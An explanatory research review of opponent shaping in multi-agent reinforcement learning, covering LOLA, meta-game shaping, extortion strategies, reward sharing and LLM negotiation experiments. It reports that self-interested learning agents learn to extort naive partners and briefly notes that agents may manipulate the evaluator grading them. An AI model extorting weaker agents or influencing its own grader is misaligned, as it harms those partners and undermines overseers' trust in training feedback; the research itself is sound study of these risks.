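# Prosocial and approval-decoupled training objectives for agents that shape other learners

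## Background: agents that influence how other agents learn

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A shaping agent takes into account that the other agents are also learning, and chooses its actions partly to influence what they learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They used "opponent" for convenience to mean any other agent, including partners.

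When one agent influences how another learns, the two can reach lasting cooperation, or one can exploit the other. Researchers have proposed several changes to training that favour cooperation. Some give the agent a prosocial objective, which puts weight on the payoffs of others, and some change the agent's update rule. A related problem arises when an agent can influence the person or model that grades its work. The aim there is to ensure that the agent gains nothing by influencing its grader.

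### Reward, policy and advantage

A reinforcement learning agent acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Foerster and colleagues set γ at 0.96 in their main experiments because cooperation needs a long horizon. With a low γ, future retaliation has little effect on the return compared with an immediate gain.

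Write V(s) for the return the agent expects from situation s, and Q(s, a) for the return it expects if it takes action a there and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage of the action is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better the action turns out than the agent's average expectation in that situation. Policy gradient methods then adjust the policy's parameters θ in small steps that raise the expected return. In the form that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, use (with the other player's action left out of the notation), the direction of the step is

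∇V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so.

This recipe does not refer to other agents. When they improve their own policies, the environment changes from the learner's point of view. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the field's basic difficulties. A naive learner improves its own reward as if the other agents were a fixed part of the environment.

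### Why two naive learners defect

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below come from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), which used them to train small language models against each other. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

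| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, each player starts from 1, and cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Defecting therefore gives a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other does. If both players cooperate half the time in a single round, each player's expected payoff is 1.5 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, for an average of 2.0. The advantages of cooperating and defecting are then −0.5 and +0.5 respectively, so the policy gradient moves both players toward defection.

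When the game is repeated, a player can use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who both do this each earn 3 a round, and if they care enough about the future, neither gains by switching to another policy. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium in this sense. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that most games of any complexity have infinitely many such equilibria, so learners have to reach a good one.

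A small model shows why naive learners tend not to cooperate. Player A cooperates with probability c after B has cooperated and with probability d after B has defected, while B cooperates with a fixed probability q in every round. Leaving out discounting and the opening round, A cooperates at the rate p = d + q(c − d), and the average rewards are 1 + 3q − p for A and 1 + 3p − q for B. B gains from cooperating more only if c − d exceeds one third, meaning that A's cooperation depends strongly enough on B's. But with B held fixed, A gets nothing in return for cooperating, so its reward falls by q for each unit of c and by 1 − q for each unit of d. Naive learning therefore drives both c and d toward zero, which closes the gap between them and leaves B with no reason to cooperate either.

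Experiments have produced the same result. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners, each a copy of a small Gemma language model, and every pair ended at 1.00 apiece across five random seeds. When the researchers gave one player a running count of the earlier moves in the episode, both still finished at 1.00. Foerster and colleagues used slightly different payoffs, −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, and their naive pairs averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs.

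### Two routes to shaping

The model also shows what a naive learner overlooks. Suppose B is naive, starts at q = 0.5, and changes q after each long episode by 0.2 times the slope of its own reward. We can compare two versions of A, one that always defects (c = d = 0) and one that plays tit-for-tat (c = 1, d = 0).

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
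| A always defects: B's cooperation rate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| A's reward per round | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| A plays tit-for-tat: B's cooperation rate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | |
| A's reward per round | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10.8 |

Playing tit-for-tat lowers A's score by half a point in the first episode and raises it by 0.9 in the second. The later gain comes entirely from B's update between the episodes, so an agent that evaluates its policy only against B's current policy never accounts for it.

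Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) accounts for the gain by including the other player's next update in the objective. A naive learner maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected return under both players' current parameters. A LOLA agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the next step the other player would take if it were a naive learner. In the table, defection scores higher than tit-for-tat under the naive objective (2.5 against 2.0), but lower under LOLA's (1.9 against 2.8).

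What makes this shaping, and not just prediction, is that Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁. The LOLA agent differentiates through the other's update, which adds a second term to its gradient:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where η is the other's step size and the subscripts on ∇ show whose parameters vary. The added term multiplies how much the agent gains when the other's parameters move by how much the agent can turn the direction in which they move. Put numbers in, with A cooperating at random (c = d = 0.5), q at 0.5 and η at 0.2. The ordinary gradient is −0.5 for both c and d. The shaping term is +1.8 for c and −1.8 for d. So the agent learns to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection, which is the way to tit-for-tat, and nobody has told it to care about B.

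Foerster and colleagues found the same tendency in training. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, compared with −1.98 for naive pairs, and their play matched tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with about 21%. In its basic form, LOLA requires access to the other agent's parameters. The researchers also tried estimating these from behaviour in the Coin Game, a small grid world where taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose points. Agents with direct access picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents using estimates. LOLA is also inconsistent when two LOLA agents play each other, because each assumes the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) aimed to fix this inconsistency.

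The other approach drops the derivatives and uses a longer horizon. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole learning process as a meta-game, in which each step is a full episode of the underlying game. The state is the set of the players' current policies, the shaping agent's move is to choose its policy for the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. Between steps, the other player updates its policy with its own learning rule. The shaping agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search to maximise its total return, Σₜ V₁(θ₁,ₜ, θ₂,ₜ), over many of these updates (100 in the matrix games). It needs no model of the other player's learning rule, because that rule is part of the meta-game's environment.

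Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this to language models. Each trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updates after every episode, while the shaping agent updates only at the end of the trial, using the reward from the whole trial. The shaping agent's only information about the other agent's learning is a running tally of past outcomes in its prompt.

Assigning credit across that gap is difficult. If a naive learner updates on a batch of a hundred parallel games, one action in one game changes its update by roughly a hundredth. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Lu's method therefore gives too much weight to the current episode, which weakens the learning signal for shaping. Their own update sums the small effects across the batch. More recently, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, reported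 learning awareness in sequence models trained against a varied set of co-players, with no assumed learning rule and no fixed division between fast and slow learners. Shaping may therefore not need either of the two main routes in the literature.

A longer horizon doesn't make the agent kinder. In the earlier small model, A can defect whenever B has reached full cooperation, then return to tit-for-tat for one episode to restore B's cooperation. A alternately earns 4 and 2.6, an average of 3.3, which is more than the 3 it would earn from steady cooperation, while B averages 1.3. Lu and colleagues saw their trained agent settle into much the same cycle against a naive learner.

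### Where a designer can intervene

One way to intervene is to change the agent's objective, meaning what it maximises. The cycle just described yields a combined 4.6 for the two players, while steady cooperation yields 6, so an agent that counted both rewards equally would prefer steady cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the objective differently, by raising the shaping agent's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and leaving the other player's payoffs unchanged.

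A designer can instead keep the objective and change the update, which determines how much credit an action receives for its effect on others. LOLA and the meta-game both do this, as does advantage alignment, which Duque and colleagues derive by assuming that every agent maximises its own expected return. Their update contains the other agent's advantage multiplied by the agent's own recent advantages. The agent remains self-interested, though the update is easy to mistake for a prosocial objective, because the other's advantage matters only insofar as the other will act on it. An update can also give an action no credit for its effect on another learner, as in myopic optimization, where an action earns credit only for its immediate feedback.

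In a matrix game, the rules fix the payoffs and players cannot change them. Many systems instead learn from an evaluator, which is a person, model or device whose judgements supply the training signal. An agent may find it easier to change those judgements than to do the task better. Decoupled approval addresses this problem by asking the evaluator about an action drawn independently of the one the agent took. Neither a prosocial objective nor a more sophisticated update rule addresses it, because both rely on the feedback being accurate.

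### Four tests

Du and colleagues describe the goal as an agent that cooperates reciprocally with like-minded partners and resists exploitation. Testing with a single partner cannot show both abilities, so judging a method requires four partners.

In the running example, an agent should earn close to 3 against a copy of itself, and earning 1 is a failure. Against a defector, it should earn about 1, while a policy that keeps cooperating earns 0 and is exploitable. Against an unconditional cooperator, an agent that earns 3 leaves its partner with 3, and an agent that earns 4 leaves its partner with nothing. A purely selfish agent should take the 4, because a fixed cooperator never learns or retaliates. This test therefore measures restraint, and a method can do badly on it even if there is no fault in its learning.

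An agent that always cooperates passes the tests with copies of itself and with an unconditional cooperator, but fails against a defector. An agent that always defects passes only the test against a defector. Tit-for-tat passes all three, although it loses the first round to a defector. Duque and colleagues ran these tests in the Coin Game and report that their agents cooperated with themselves and with the unconditional cooperator, and that the defector did not exploit them. However, they tested the agents after training, and neither side kept learning during the tests.

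The remaining partner is an agent trained against the method, ideally while the method is still learning. Foerster and colleagues began by testing LOLA against a version that anticipates LOLA's own update. That version got −1.17, worse than the −1.04 that LOLA agents get against each other. The researchers took this as encouraging but warned that a global search might do better. It did when Lu and colleagues used evolutionary search to train a meta-game agent against LOLA. Their agent earned −0.73 and held LOLA to −2.09, below the score for mutual defection. Their appendix reports that the same set-up trained by policy gradient finished level with LOLA, at −1.03 to −1.02. This matters for any claim of robustness, because LOLA would have looked safe if they had tried only policy gradient.

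## What self-interested shaping produces by itself

Agents that shape others for their own reward sometimes end up cooperating and sometimes take most of the gains, depending largely on which partners they train with. Any prosocial term has to improve on this baseline, which is already good in some settings.

### Extortion in the running example

Tit-for-tat gets a naive partner to cooperate by returning its cooperation in full, but a stingier policy can have the same effect. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' scores. In extortion, that relation gives the player most of what the pair earns above the payoff for mutual defection, P. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, write it as

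A's payoff − P = χ × (B's payoff − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1.

In the running example P is 1. For χ = 3, their formulas allow a simple policy: A cooperates with probability 0.6 after B has cooperated, and never after B has defected. Over a long game, A therefore cooperates 0.6 times as often as B, however B plays. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, so if B cooperates at rate q, the average payoffs are

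A: 1 + 3q − 0.6q = 1 + 2.4q

B: 1 + 3(0.6q) − q = 1 + 0.8q.

A's gain over mutual defection is always three times B's. B's payoff still rises with q, so B's best reply is to cooperate in every round. A then gets 3.4 and B gets 1.8, which is 0.4 more for A and 1.2 less for B than under steady mutual cooperation.

A could be even harsher. The table compares three policies that never cooperate after a defection, each played against the naive learner from the earlier example.

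| A cooperates after cooperation with probability | χ | A's final payoff | B's final payoff | Slope of B's reward | Updates until B cooperates fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 13 |

Harsher terms give B less reason to cooperate, so B learns more slowly. At a probability of one third, B has no incentive to cooperate. How harsh a self-interested shaper should be therefore depends on how long it expects to play. Over four episodes, A earns the most with a probability of 0.6, totaling 11.1, compared with 10.8 for tit-for-tat and 9.8 for 0.4. Over a hundred episodes, A earns the most with the harshest policy, 0.4, totaling about 351, compared with 338 for 0.6 and 299 for tit-for-tat.

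Extortion has two weaknesses. If both players use it, each cooperates only 0.6 times as often as the other, so cooperation dies out and each earns 1. It also backfires against a partner who won't adapt to it. Suppose B always returns cooperation, forgives one defection in ten, and never changes this policy. Extorting B then earns A only 1.52 and B 1.17, while returning B's cooperation in full would earn each of them 3. Chen and Fu call such strategies "unbending", because an extorter maximises its own payoff against them by offering a fair split. A naive learner is the opposite, because it moves toward whatever earns it more under A's policy.

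People fall somewhere in between. Chen and Fu describe experiments in which human players cooperated much less with extorting programs, which lowered both sides' payoffs. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, however, extortion outperformed a generous strategy when sessions were long and participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extorting players had a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

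### Learning-aware policy gradients

Shaping agents can learn extortion without being programmed to do it. Meulemans and colleagues used their method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), to train each agent on its own reward, and found that the agents learned to extort naive partners.

As in Lu's meta-game, the partner's learning is part of the environment. The naive partner plays B games in parallel and then updates on all of them together. With J as the agent's total reward across many such updates, averaged over the parallel games, the gradient is

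∇J = E[ Σ (1/B) (N + L) ∇ log π(a | h) ].

The sum runs over every step of every parallel game, and h is the game's full history, including earlier episodes. N is the agent's remaining reward in the current episode of that one game. L is its reward from all later episodes, added up over all B games. An action affects N directly, but it affects L through the partner's update. L covers the whole batch because that update changes how the partner plays in every game.

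The formula needs neither the partner's parameters nor derivatives through the partner's update. It also quantifies the researchers' objection to Lu's method, which does not divide N by B. With batches of 16 games, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, that method gives the current episode sixteen times too much weight. Raw samples of the gradient are very noisy, so the researchers estimated advantages instead.

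In the main experiment, the researchers trained four learning-aware agents at once. Each match lasted 20 episodes of 10 rounds. In each match, an agent met a naive learner with probability 0.75 and another learning-aware agent otherwise. It had to infer from play which type it faced.

Against naive partners alone, the trained agents first brought down the partner's defection rate and then exploited it toward the end of the match. In the mixed pool they went on extorting naive learners but cooperated with each other. When the researchers removed the naive learners, the remaining agents defected. The whole mixed pool also defected when its agents used Lu's update, so both the estimator and the mixture mattered. (Lu and colleagues had obtained cooperation with their update, but in a simpler setting with small tables of probabilities and exact returns.)

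### Why extorters can teach each other to cooperate

It seems odd that adding exploitable partners makes the other agents cooperate. To find out why, Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies that had just five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. This let them calculate gradients exactly.

Against naive learners, the agents moved from permanent defection toward policies that closely fit Press and Dyson's extortion formula. When two of these extorters continued training against each other, both became cooperative.

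The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose both players start with the extorting policy above, cooperating with probability 0.6 after cooperation and 0 after defection. Each earns 1 but would earn more by cooperating more, because the other player rewards cooperation. If both follow the ordinary policy gradient in the earlier small model, they first begin to forgive some defections, then return cooperation more reliably. The gap between the two probabilities narrows to about 0.43, still above the one third needed for cooperating more to raise a player's earnings. It then widens again, and both players reach full cooperation, earning 3 each.

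Two players who start from permanent defection have no such path, because neither rewards the other for cooperating. Adding naive learners to the pool creates one, because an agent that always defects can earn more from them by sometimes returning their cooperation. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium in the mixed pool.

Naive partners probably also make agents less forgiving. In the small model, the two former extorters end up cooperating after roughly 40% of defections, which a defector could exploit. Playing with naive learners lowers that rate, because forgiving their defections weakens their reason to cooperate. The pool therefore contains opposing pressures toward extortion and toward cooperation, and Meulemans and colleagues attribute the stable result to the balance between them.

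They explain LOLA's success in the same way. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the real partner's parameters. After a few updates, this simulated partner still plays much like the real one, so both pressures act on the LOLA agent. After many updates, it has moved far from the real one and only the incentive to extort is left.

The researchers tested this by varying the number of simulated updates. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while pairs that looked 20 steps ahead earned little. A new naive learner trained against one of the 20-step policies ended up cooperating on unfair terms, which showed that the policy was extorting and not simply defecting. Adding the ordinary gradient against the real partner raised the payoffs again. In this experiment, looking further ahead without that gradient left two self-interested agents worse off.

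Meulemans and colleagues also tried their method in a small grid game where players earn reward by collecting apples. Apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, but cleaning takes time away from harvesting. Players can also "zap" each other to freeze them for a few steps. The learning-aware agents got naive partners to do the larger share of the cleaning and to zap less, yet these partners earned more than they did against agents trained with the competing methods. When learning-aware agents from a mixed pool met each other, they divided the cleaning more fairly. An exploited partner can therefore still earn more than it otherwise would, just as B's 1.8 under extortion is worse than 3 but better than 1.

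### Varied partners in place of naive learners

Meulemans's method requires a supply of naive learners and long matches in which one side updates its parameters repeatedly while the other waits. Weis and colleagues removed both requirements.

Their agents are recurrent networks that read the history of a single 100-round game. An agent plays another learner in half of its training games and a fixed opponent, whose five cooperation probabilities are drawn at random, in the other half. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it has, so it learns to infer this during the game and adjust its play. The researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that the network's behaviour changes with the history it has read while its parameters stay the same.

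This adjustment serves the same function as the naive learner's updates. Within a game, the agent adapts quickly to its opponent, which makes it vulnerable to extortion. Between games, ordinary training gradually teaches it to exploit other agents that adapt in the same way. The same agent therefore fills both roles, which earlier methods assigned to separate agents.

Agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other under both training algorithms tested. One was a standard actor-critic method, which adjusts the policy using estimated advantages. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards, then favours the actions that score well in the network's simulated continuations.

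Two control experiments show that variety in opponents helped because it forced the agents to adapt during play. When agents trained only against another learner, they ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers kept the random opponents but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. An agent with that information can learn a set response to each opponent and has no need to adapt.

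Weis and colleagues also trained each stage separately. An agent trained only on random fixed opponents learned to respond well to each one within a single game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Two such extorters learned to cooperate when trained together.

This last stage was less reliable with the actor-critic method. Pairs of extorters moved toward cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Against their frozen partners, the actor-critic extorter averaged about 1.25 a round and the predictive one about 0.9, compared with 1 for steady mutual cooperation. The researchers could not tell whether the actor-critic extorter was a better exploiter or had an easier target.

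Weis and colleagues suggest that their result may carry over to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. This remains a conjecture, since their networks had 128 hidden units and played only the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The evidence for the whole mechanism is also fairly narrow, because both papers come from the same Google team and share several authors.

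### Larger games

Shaping has raised joint payoffs in bigger environments too, though the partner did not always benefit. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHAPER, a simplified version of Lu's method. It uses one recurrent network that keeps its memory between episodes while the partner learns. An evolutionary search trains the network to maximise its own total reward against naive learners.

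The table gives average payoffs after training. In the plain prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. In the grid version, called IPD in the Matrix, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet.

| Game | SHAPER | Its naive partner | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, per round | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.0 each |
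| Coin Game, per episode | 4.63 | −3.35 | 0.47 and 0.26 |
| IPD in the Matrix, per episode | 22.44 | 21.49 | 5.56 each |

The combined payoff rose in all three games, but the partner gained only in the last. In the plain prisoner's dilemma the partner did worse than under mutual defection, which goes beyond the extortion that Press and Dyson described. A player who always defects in this game can't average less than −2. SHAPER's partner got −2.8 because its learning kept leading it away from always defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues saw something similar with language models, where a shaping agent earned 3.96 a round and its partner 0.10.

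In the grid game, SHAPER's partner ended up nearly four times better off than it would have been with another naive learner, but SHAPER achieved this by restricting the partner's choices. Early on, SHAPER collected almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, leaving its partner little to pick up except "cooperate" coins. The partner was then rewarded for cooperating and learned to keep doing so. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that a skilled agent could stop a new partner from learning at all by reaching every coin first. They had to change what the players could see before new partners could learn properly.

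Shapers that had trained only against naive learners had mixed results when paired with each other. Two SHAPER agents earned about 16.5 each in the grid game, less than either side earned when SHAPER played a naive partner. Two agents trained with the Good Shepherd, a related method without memory across episodes, earned 0 each, but a SHAPER agent and a Good Shepherd agent earned 28.6 and 20.2 when paired. Skill at shaping naive learners is therefore a poor predictor of how two shapers will do when they first meet.

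Khan and colleagues warn that people could use shaping to harm society, and they give this risk as a reason to study it. They think immediate harm is unlikely because the methods are still at an early stage. Their results illustrate the concern. They trained SHAPER the same way for three games, and its partner prospered in one but lost in the other two.

### Does this make prosocial terms unnecessary?

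There is a reasonable case for relying on self-interested shaping alone. Mutual shaping produces cooperation without anyone deciding how much weight an agent should give to others. It can work between agents built by different organisations, which might never agree to share rewards. Khan and colleagues object that many existing methods for social dilemmas alter the rewards and therefore the game, so success may show only that the designer has removed the dilemma. If Weis and colleagues are right, developers may get cooperation from ordinary training as long as the partners are varied enough.

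But these agents cooperate with partners that can push back and extort those that can't. In Meulemans and colleagues' mixed pool, the same agent did both, depending on its partner. This follows from its objective, since an agent trained on its own reward has no reason to leave a naive learner with a reward of 3 when it can leave it with 1.8.

The second reading fits the evidence better. Cooperation depends on agents having roughly equal power, and most of the interactions designers worry about are probably unequal. Agents differ in memory, how far ahead they plan and how often they update. For example, a system that learns from each day's interactions may meet one trained on thousands of simulated learners. The balance can fail even among equals, as it did for LOLA agents that looked too far ahead and for some of the actor-critic pairs. The mixture may not last either, because selection among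 learning rules could remove the naive learners that keep losing.

The weaker party does not always suffer. Naive learners benefited in the apple game and in IPD in the Matrix, and a designer whose only alternative is mutual defection might accept such an outcome. A prosocial term adds little when two capable shapers already earn 3 each. To be useful, it has to raise the weaker side's payoff in unequal pairings without leaving the agent exploitable by a defector.

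## Rewarding each agent for the others' payoffs

The simplest prosocial objective adds the other players' rewards to the agent's own. With two players, the agent trains on

own reward + w × the other's reward.

The agent is selfish at w = 0 and trains on the summed reward at w = 1. When every agent uses w = 1, they all have the same objective. Naive learners can use the method because it needs no model of how the partner learns.

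### How much weight is enough

In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so a player who puts weight w on the other's payoff gains −1 + 3w by cooperating instead of defecting. The table gives the row player's weighted payoffs.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 4w |
| Defect | 4 | 1 + w |

At w = 1/3, the two entries in each column are equal. Above 1/3, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does.

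Naive learners then don't need tit-for-tat. If both players cooperate half the time and train on the summed reward, each expects a total of 5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so the advantages are +1 and −1, compared with −0.5 and +0.5 under selfish rewards. The same policy gradient method that previously led to mutual defection therefore moves both players toward cooperation.

### Keeping a share and giving away the rest

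A weight changes what an agent trains on, but no reward changes hands. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, studied real transfers. In their "reward exchange", n players agree before the game that each will keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Each player then receives

s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × the sum of the others' rewards.

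With two players, a cooperator loses s points and gains 3(1 − s) points from the three it gives its partner. Cooperating is strictly better when 3(1 − s) > s, which means s < 3/4, and the players are indifferent at s = 3/4. This is equivalent to the earlier condition, since a player that keeps three quarters of its own reward and receives one quarter of the other's weights the other's reward one third as much as its own.

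The self-interest level of a game is the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while still preferring to cooperate. It is 3/4 in the running example and can never be lower than 1/n in a game with n players. A player who keeps 1/n of its own reward and receives 1/n of each other player's gets an equal share of the total. In a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it, every act of cooperation raises that total, so each player does better by cooperating. Training on the summed reward is equivalent up to a constant factor, so it always removes the incentive to defect, though much less sharing is often enough.

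Real transfers also compensate a cooperator when the other player defects, which a weight does not. Suppose both players agree to s = 3/4, and then one cooperates and the other defects. The defector earns 4 and hands over 1, so the cooperator finishes with 1 instead of 0, and the defector with 3 instead of 4. But the players need a currency they value equally and a way to enforce the agreement. For enforcement, Willis and colleagues mention legal contracts, blockchain contracts and programs that can inspect each other before playing.

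Even then, a player may have reason not to sign an agreement. In the game of Chicken, a player gains by defecting only if the other cooperates. A player who is confident that the other will cooperate expects a payoff of 4 without an agreement and 3 with one.

### What changes in larger groups

Suppose each player's cooperation still costs 1, but the benefit of 3 is spread equally over all the others. The weight that makes cooperation worthwhile is still one third, because the cost and the total benefit have not changed. But each player can keep a smaller share of its own reward, since it has to put that weight on n − 1 other rewards. The self-interest level becomes 3/(n + 2), which is 3/5 for three players, 1/4 for ten and about 0.03 for a hundred.

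Equal sharing is wasteful, though, when each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, because there is no point in giving rewards to anyone else. Willis and colleagues therefore define a general self-interest level, which allows any pattern of transfers and measures the share kept by whoever keeps least. They worked out the level for four ways of connecting the players. The running example's payoffs give these values.

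| Who gains from a player's cooperation | General level, 10 players | As the group grows |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour only | 0.75 | stays at 0.75 |
| Everyone, near neighbours most | 0.44 | falls to 0.43 |
| Everyone equally | 0.25 | falls toward 0 |
| A central player gains from all the others, and they gain only from the central player | 0.25 | falls toward 0 |

With equal sharing, all four games would have a level of 0.25 at ten players. Targeted transfers triple this to 0.75 in the first game, where each player passes a quarter of its reward to the one player whose cooperation benefits it. In the last game, the central player limits the level because it has to give every other player a reason to cooperate. So large groups need heavy sharing when each player's cooperation helps everyone a little, but not in every game.

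For games without such a regular structure, Willis and colleagues find the best transfers with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The computing time roughly triples with each added player. On a laptop, the computation took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17.

Aligned incentives also don't solve coordination problems. In one of their three-player games, total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Equal sharing can make each of the three possible arrangements stable, but it gives the players no way to tell which of them should defect. They can choose the defector in advance, and transfers can then make that arrangement dominant, but the player who keeps least keeps only 3/11 of its own reward.

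### Estimating the level by training

These calculations start from a table of payoffs, which most reinforcement learning environments lack. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the level by training agents in Markov games, where players act over many steps and their actions change the situation they face next.

The researchers began with a single agent and added others until the game was full, training each only on its own reward. They then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in stages of 9,000 episodes. They estimated the level as the largest s at which the group's total reward was not significantly worse than the best total they measured. They started from selfish policies because, if agents leave a selfish equilibrium once s is low enough, agents that start from other policies would probably learn to cooperate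 too.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Groups of two to four selfish agents kept the patches alive, but with five or more the harvest collapsed because each agent bore too little of the harm from overpicking. Sharing rewards reversed the collapse. The average total was 295 when agents kept 0.33 of their reward and 540 when they kept 0.29, so the estimated level lies between 0.29 and 0.33.

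For Clean Up, a seven-player game with the same river-cleaning dilemma as the apple game described earlier, the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.29, compared with a lower bound of 0.14 for seven players. An agent in these two games therefore has to value another agent's apple at between a third and a half of its own. One agent in Clean Up became a full-time cleaner, which a selfish agent would have no reason to do, because it picked no apples and received only its share of what the others picked.

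A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. It has a selfish kind of mushroom and a kind that benefits everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so the shared kind is better in the long run even for a selfish agent. Selfish learners missed this when they started training in the full game, because the benefit arrived many steps later. Poor results from selfish agents are therefore not enough to show that their interests conflict. Reward exchange slightly lowered the total reward in this game.

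The estimates come from five training runs per setting, and Willis and colleagues say that longer training or more runs could shift them. The estimates also depend on the learning algorithm, since the highest total payoff these learners reached may be well below what the game allows.

### Exploitation by selfish partners

If the weight on the partner's payoff makes cooperation dominant, the agent will cooperate even with a partner who always defects. In the running example, an agent trained on the summed reward receives 4 for cooperating with a defector (its own 0 plus the partner's 4) and 2 for defecting. Continuing to cooperate therefore maximizes its training reward, even though its own payoff is 0.

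The small model from the first section shows how training produces unconditional cooperation. With B's cooperation rate fixed at q, the summed reward is 2 + 2q + 2p, where p is the rate at which A cooperates. The reward rises with A's cooperation whether B has cooperated or defected, so training pushes A's probability of cooperating to 1 in both cases. Lowering w, the weight on B's payoff, doesn't make A's cooperation depend on B's. In this game, any w above one third favours cooperation against both kinds of partner, and any w below it favours defection against both.

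Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, measured the damage in a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. Two language models divide ten coins in each round. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims total more than ten, each player receives coins in proportion to its claim. The best joint policy is to report hands honestly and let the player with the winning hand take everything, which gives each player an average of 50 a round.

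The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either each copy's own reward or the summed reward, with eight runs of each. The table shows average reward per round.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward with summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Selfish with selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward with selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |

Agents trained on summed reward played the game almost perfectly with each other. Against a selfish partner, they earned 10 points less than a selfish agent would have, and the partner earned nearly twice what it could get from another selfish agent. They gave away more than an agent that claimed everything with the winning hand and nothing with the losing one, which would still have averaged 25 against a partner who always claimed all ten coins. Partners trained with advantage alignment also exploited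 them somewhat, earning 44.9 to their 37.1.

The exploited pairing still produced a combined payoff of 68.1, compared with 55 for two selfish agents. An agent rewarded only for the sum therefore has no incentive to retaliate, just as in the running example. The cooperating agent bears the entire loss, and the selfish agent has a strong incentive to stay selfish.

Duque and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 with small networks and a simpler negotiation game, in which both players could see how much each item was worth to the other. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy gradient method. Agents trained on the summed reward did well with each other, but selfish PPO agents exploited them, and the summed-reward agents never learned to stop cooperating in response. The researchers also trained summed-reward agents for Commons Harvest and tested five copies alongside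 two exploiters. These summed-reward agents did worse than the researchers' advantage alignment agents, which kept more of the apple patches alive.

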